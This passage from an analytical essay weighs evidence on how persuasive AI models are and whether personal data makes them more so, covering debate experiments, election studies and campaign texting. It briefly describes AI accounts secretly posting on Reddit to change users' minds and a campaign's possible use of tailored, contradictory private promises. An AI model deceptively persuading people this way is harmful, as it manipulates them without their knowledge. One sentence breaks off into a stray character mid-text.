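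Conversation added 2.94 points over static messages for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. These gains include any effects of adapting to the person, longer exposure and additional arguments, so they set a rough upper limit on what adaptation contributed, unless some other feature of conversation reduces persuasion. A cleaner test would apply false targeting to conversation by showing some participants replies that the model had written for somebody else. The Institute's experiments had no such condition.

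The experiments also tested only a short profile and a paragraph of reasons. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that assistants such as ChatGPT store memories about their users and use them when answering. Months of someone's conversations could reveal much more than a survey, so the 0.43-point estimate may not apply to such data.

### The 81.2% figure and its correction

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people take part in short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants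 rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

Compared with human opponents who had no personal data, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, with an interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. This figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. It is an increase in odds, not probability. Salvi and colleagues explain that when GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

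GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.9% relative to humans, which was not statistically significant. The odds ratio was 1.812 with personal data and 1.219 without it, so tailoring raised the odds by 48.7% (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487). The original article reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that GPT-4 with personal data "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without it.

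Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that conclusion in September because of a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. According to the corrected article, this comparison alone cannot establish that personal data gave GPT-4 an additional advantage. The finding that GPT-4 with personal data beat human debaters still stands.

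The old reading persisted after the correction. *Sensed but Not Told*, from November 2026, correctly describes the result as GPT-4 outperforming human debaters. But *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, from October, cites the 81.2% as confirming the size of personalization's effect, although the same sentence names the human comparison group. It later describes the figure as an increase in "the probability of persuasion with personalization" and uses it to calculate that the experiment needed 731 participants. The same calculation with 48.7% would have given about 1,640, roughly twice the 835 people who took part.

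The data may still have helped, and having it in advance may have mattered more in these debates than usual. Participants argued for an assigned side, so GPT-4 could learn less about their own views from their replies than it could in an ordinary conversation. But Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4's arguments had very similar linguistic features with and without the data, which makes a large effect harder to explain.

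The estimate is compatible with the 0.43-point gain in the Institute's study, though it looks far larger. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to about 3% higher odds, which is inside the interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. In points, that interval runs from about −0.4 to +11. The conversion is rough because the studies used different scales and tasks, but the estimate from Salvi and colleagues is clearly much less precise. They had only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 conditions. With so few, an estimate had to reach about +53% to be statistically significant, so a significant result would have greatly exaggerated a true gain of 3%. Reliably detecting a gain that small would take more than 50,000 debates per condition.

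## Evidence from campaigns, and what it means for fears of AI persuasion

People who worry about AI persuasion may fear that personal data gives a model special power over individuals, that models persuade strongly whatever they know about the listener, or that AI will change election results. The experiments weaken the first fear, since personal data added only 0.43 points in the largest of them. The second fear remains, because a model can persuade people without knowing anything about them, and newer studies suggest that the best models now do this better than expert humans. These findings may not carry over to elections, because researchers pay people to listen and campaigns usually do not.

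### How strongly AI persuades

Early comparisons found models and people about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies and put the difference at 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and much stronger human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, a person or a model argued for one of ten UK policy positions, typically for about 14 minutes, while a control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

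The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
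|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This fits the information-density explanation, although a word limit also restricts everything else a model can put in a message.

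None of the four experiments varied personal data, so they cannot show whether tailoring would widen the AI's lead. The human conversations hint that it might not. In 71% of them, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the model increased it by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that such small sums may be a poor guide to real donations. That is a fair criticism of the size of the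 effect, but the result still shows that AI can change behavior as well as survey answers.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied persuasion about candidates instead of policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, participants talked with a model that backed one of the two leading candidates. They were more likely to say they would vote for a candidate if their model backed that candidate rather than the rival, by 2 to 3 percentage points in the US, 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. These differences combine the effects of two opposing models, so the change from before to after a conversation is a better guide to what one campaign could achieve. In the US, that change was 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

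In the Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues compared personalized and non-personalized versions of the model and found no significant difference in their effects on vote choice. But the intervals around the main effects extended 4 to 5 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference.

Among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the standard pro-Trzaskowski model raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points relative to the model backing his rival, Karol Nawrocki. Removing personalization reduced this effect by 5.2 points (P = 0.016), eliminating it, so personalization may help to mobilize supporters. However, prompting the model to avoid facts or to be less specific also nearly eliminated or reversed the effect, although the result for avoiding facts was not quite significant. Because all three changes had similar results, the standard group's score may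 have been high by chance. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the standard model had no significant effect on turnout even with personalization.

### What happened when campaigns tried it

Voters have to notice a message and decide to engage with it before it can persuade them. In the experiments, people had already agreed to take part. In Lin and colleagues' study, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). It is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics.

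According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 midterms used language models to hold text conversations with voters, recording their concerns and sometimes trying to change their minds. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* explains that a human usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

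Most voters do not reply to texts from AI chatbots. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but that is not evidence of whether the texts helped. A partner at Vector Political, an AI texting firm, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond. He和

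If the roughly 10,000 Wisconsin voters who replied had shifted their vote choice by 2 points, as Americans did in Lin and colleagues' experiment, the campaign would have gained about 200 votes from 1.1 million people. The real number could be higher or lower, because people who answer a political text differ from those who ignore it.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a political chatbot could get people's attention. They ran Meta ads that offered people $1 to talk with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, again about 0.9%.

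Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video ads. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites nearly the same figures as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become. But the comparison depends on an assumption that favours chatbots. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would work as well in the real world as in their surveys, while a video ad would keep only 1% of its survey effect. That 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted, whose median guess was 14%. Using 14% for the ads lowers their cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their survey effect, which the experts were not asked about, they would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter.

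Chen and colleagues also found that chatbots persuaded no better than campaign ads even when everyone paid attention. This result may understate how persuasive AI can be. Their chatbots wrote a median of 258 to 281 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the models in the expert study wrote in one reply, and the prompts emphasized rapport and listening as well as argument.

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. The texting figures support this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms and that Republicans bought about 90% of those ads, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points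 in key races. He also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

Tadepalli's conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. Polls miss for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. Using AI to make a video is also quite different from having a model argue with a voter. A few hundred votes from text conversations would not show up in an election result, so the lack of a visible swing is consistent with the effects researchers have measured. The lack of a swing does suggest that AI did not overwhelm other influences on the vote.

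Some evidence of persuasion comes from outside paid studies. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and the accounts changed more minds than 98% of human users did. But people post there to invite counterarguments, so the accounts did not have to win their attention first.

A campaign could test its chatbot properly by waiting until voters reply and then randomly assigning them to a persuasive or neutral conversation. Detecting a 2-point effect on vote choice would take roughly 10,000 people in each group, about twice as many as replied in Wisconsin. If the campaign instead randomized who received the first text, the 1% reply rate would dilute the effect to 0.02 points, and the test would need almost 100 million people in each group.

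### Whether a small gain matters if tailoring is almost free

The 0.43 points are an average change in people's opinion of one policy on a 100-point scale, not a 0.43% change in the vote. Many of those people will vote for other reasons, and the effect is limited to people who have the conversation and may not last until they vote. These limits weaken the argument that even 0.43 points is worth having because elections can be close and adding a voter's details to a prompt costs almost nothing.

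Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1% reply. Assume, generously, that each point of opinion change becomes one percentage point of votes, and that it fades as it did for GPT-4o conversations in the Institute's study, where 36% of the effect remained after a month.

| | Generic conversation | Added by personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 8.5 points | 0.43 points |
| Votes from 10,000 conversations | 850 | 43 |
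| Votes left after a month | about 310 | about 16 |

Even these numbers are probably too high for a presidential race. A conversation in Lin and colleagues' US experiment moved vote choice by about 2 points, a quarter of what the table assumes. Effects also continue to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the expert study five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

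A campaign might still want the 16 votes, if its data were accurate enough to avoid the losses from false targeting. But its opponents can tailor their messages too, and the gain grows only with the number of people reached. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar pattern in campaigns' advertising experiments, where finding a more persuasive ad mainly benefited campaigns with enough money to show it widely.

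Sara Fagen, a political strategist who worked on George W. Bush's 2004 campaign, expects tailoring on a much larger scale. In *You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026), she predicts that some time after 2028 an audience of "20 million people will get 20 million different campaigns". If all 20 million had a conversation with a model, personal data would add 86,000 votes under the table's assumptions, before any of the effect faded. That could decide a close election. But the same conversations would produce 1.7 million votes without any personal data, so the conversations themselves are a greater concern than the tailoring.

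Personal data might do more to get people to answer the first text than to persuade them afterwards. Raising the reply rate from 1% to 1.05% would bring in about 500 more conversations and win as many votes as tailoring all 10,000. Experiments that pay everyone to take part cannot measure an effect on reply rates.

### Uses of personal data that the experiments do not test

Campaigns use personal data to choose whom to contact as well as what to say. Fagen recalls that the Bush campaign used an algorithm to identify supporters and people it needed to persuade, wherever they lived. The Wisconsin group also used data to find undecided voters, though its chatbot gave them all the same information. Choosing the audience can matter a great deal. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, the models mostly changed preferences among the candidate's opponents, and mostly raised the stated likelihood of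 voting among people who already supported the candidate. A campaign that can tell these groups apart can send opponents a persuasive message and remind supporters to vote.

Turnout may be a more promising target than opinion, because a supporter who might stay at home does not need to change sides. Among Americans in Lin and colleagues' study who were not already certain to vote, talking to a model that backed their own candidate raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4 to 5 points relative to talking to one that backed the rival. People often overstate their intention to vote, so this is weak evidence about actual turnout. Sweeney and Visnaw measured behaviour in *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*. They sent a single text to inactive voters in Ohio, and 5% updated their registration, compared with 4% of those who got no text. Data from a broker helped only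 by supplying the phone numbers needed to reach these voters.

A party could also use personal data to make incompatible promises, such as stricter immigration rules to one group and looser ones to another, in private texts that the groups would not compare. Most of the experiments fixed the position and varied only the argument for it, so the ranking of messages was unlikely to differ much between groups. If the promise itself can change, the best message for one group may be the worst for another, and tailoring could increase persuasion much more. Contradictory private promises would damage democratic accountability even if they moved few votes, because journalists and opponents could not challenge promises they never saw. According to NPR, North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message that a voter is talking to a virtual assistant, but this does not reveal what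 the assistant has told anyone else.

The long record that an AI assistant can build up about its user is the hardest case to judge. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that a shortage of personal interaction time limits persuasion today, and that friends and partners probably influence people far more than brief messages do. An assistant that someone consults every day already has their attention, so it would not face the main obstacle that campaigns do. The company that runs the assistant would hold this advantage, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI suppliers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Measuring how much the record itself adds would require months of repeated conversations, with the assistant's memory switched off for a random half of its users.
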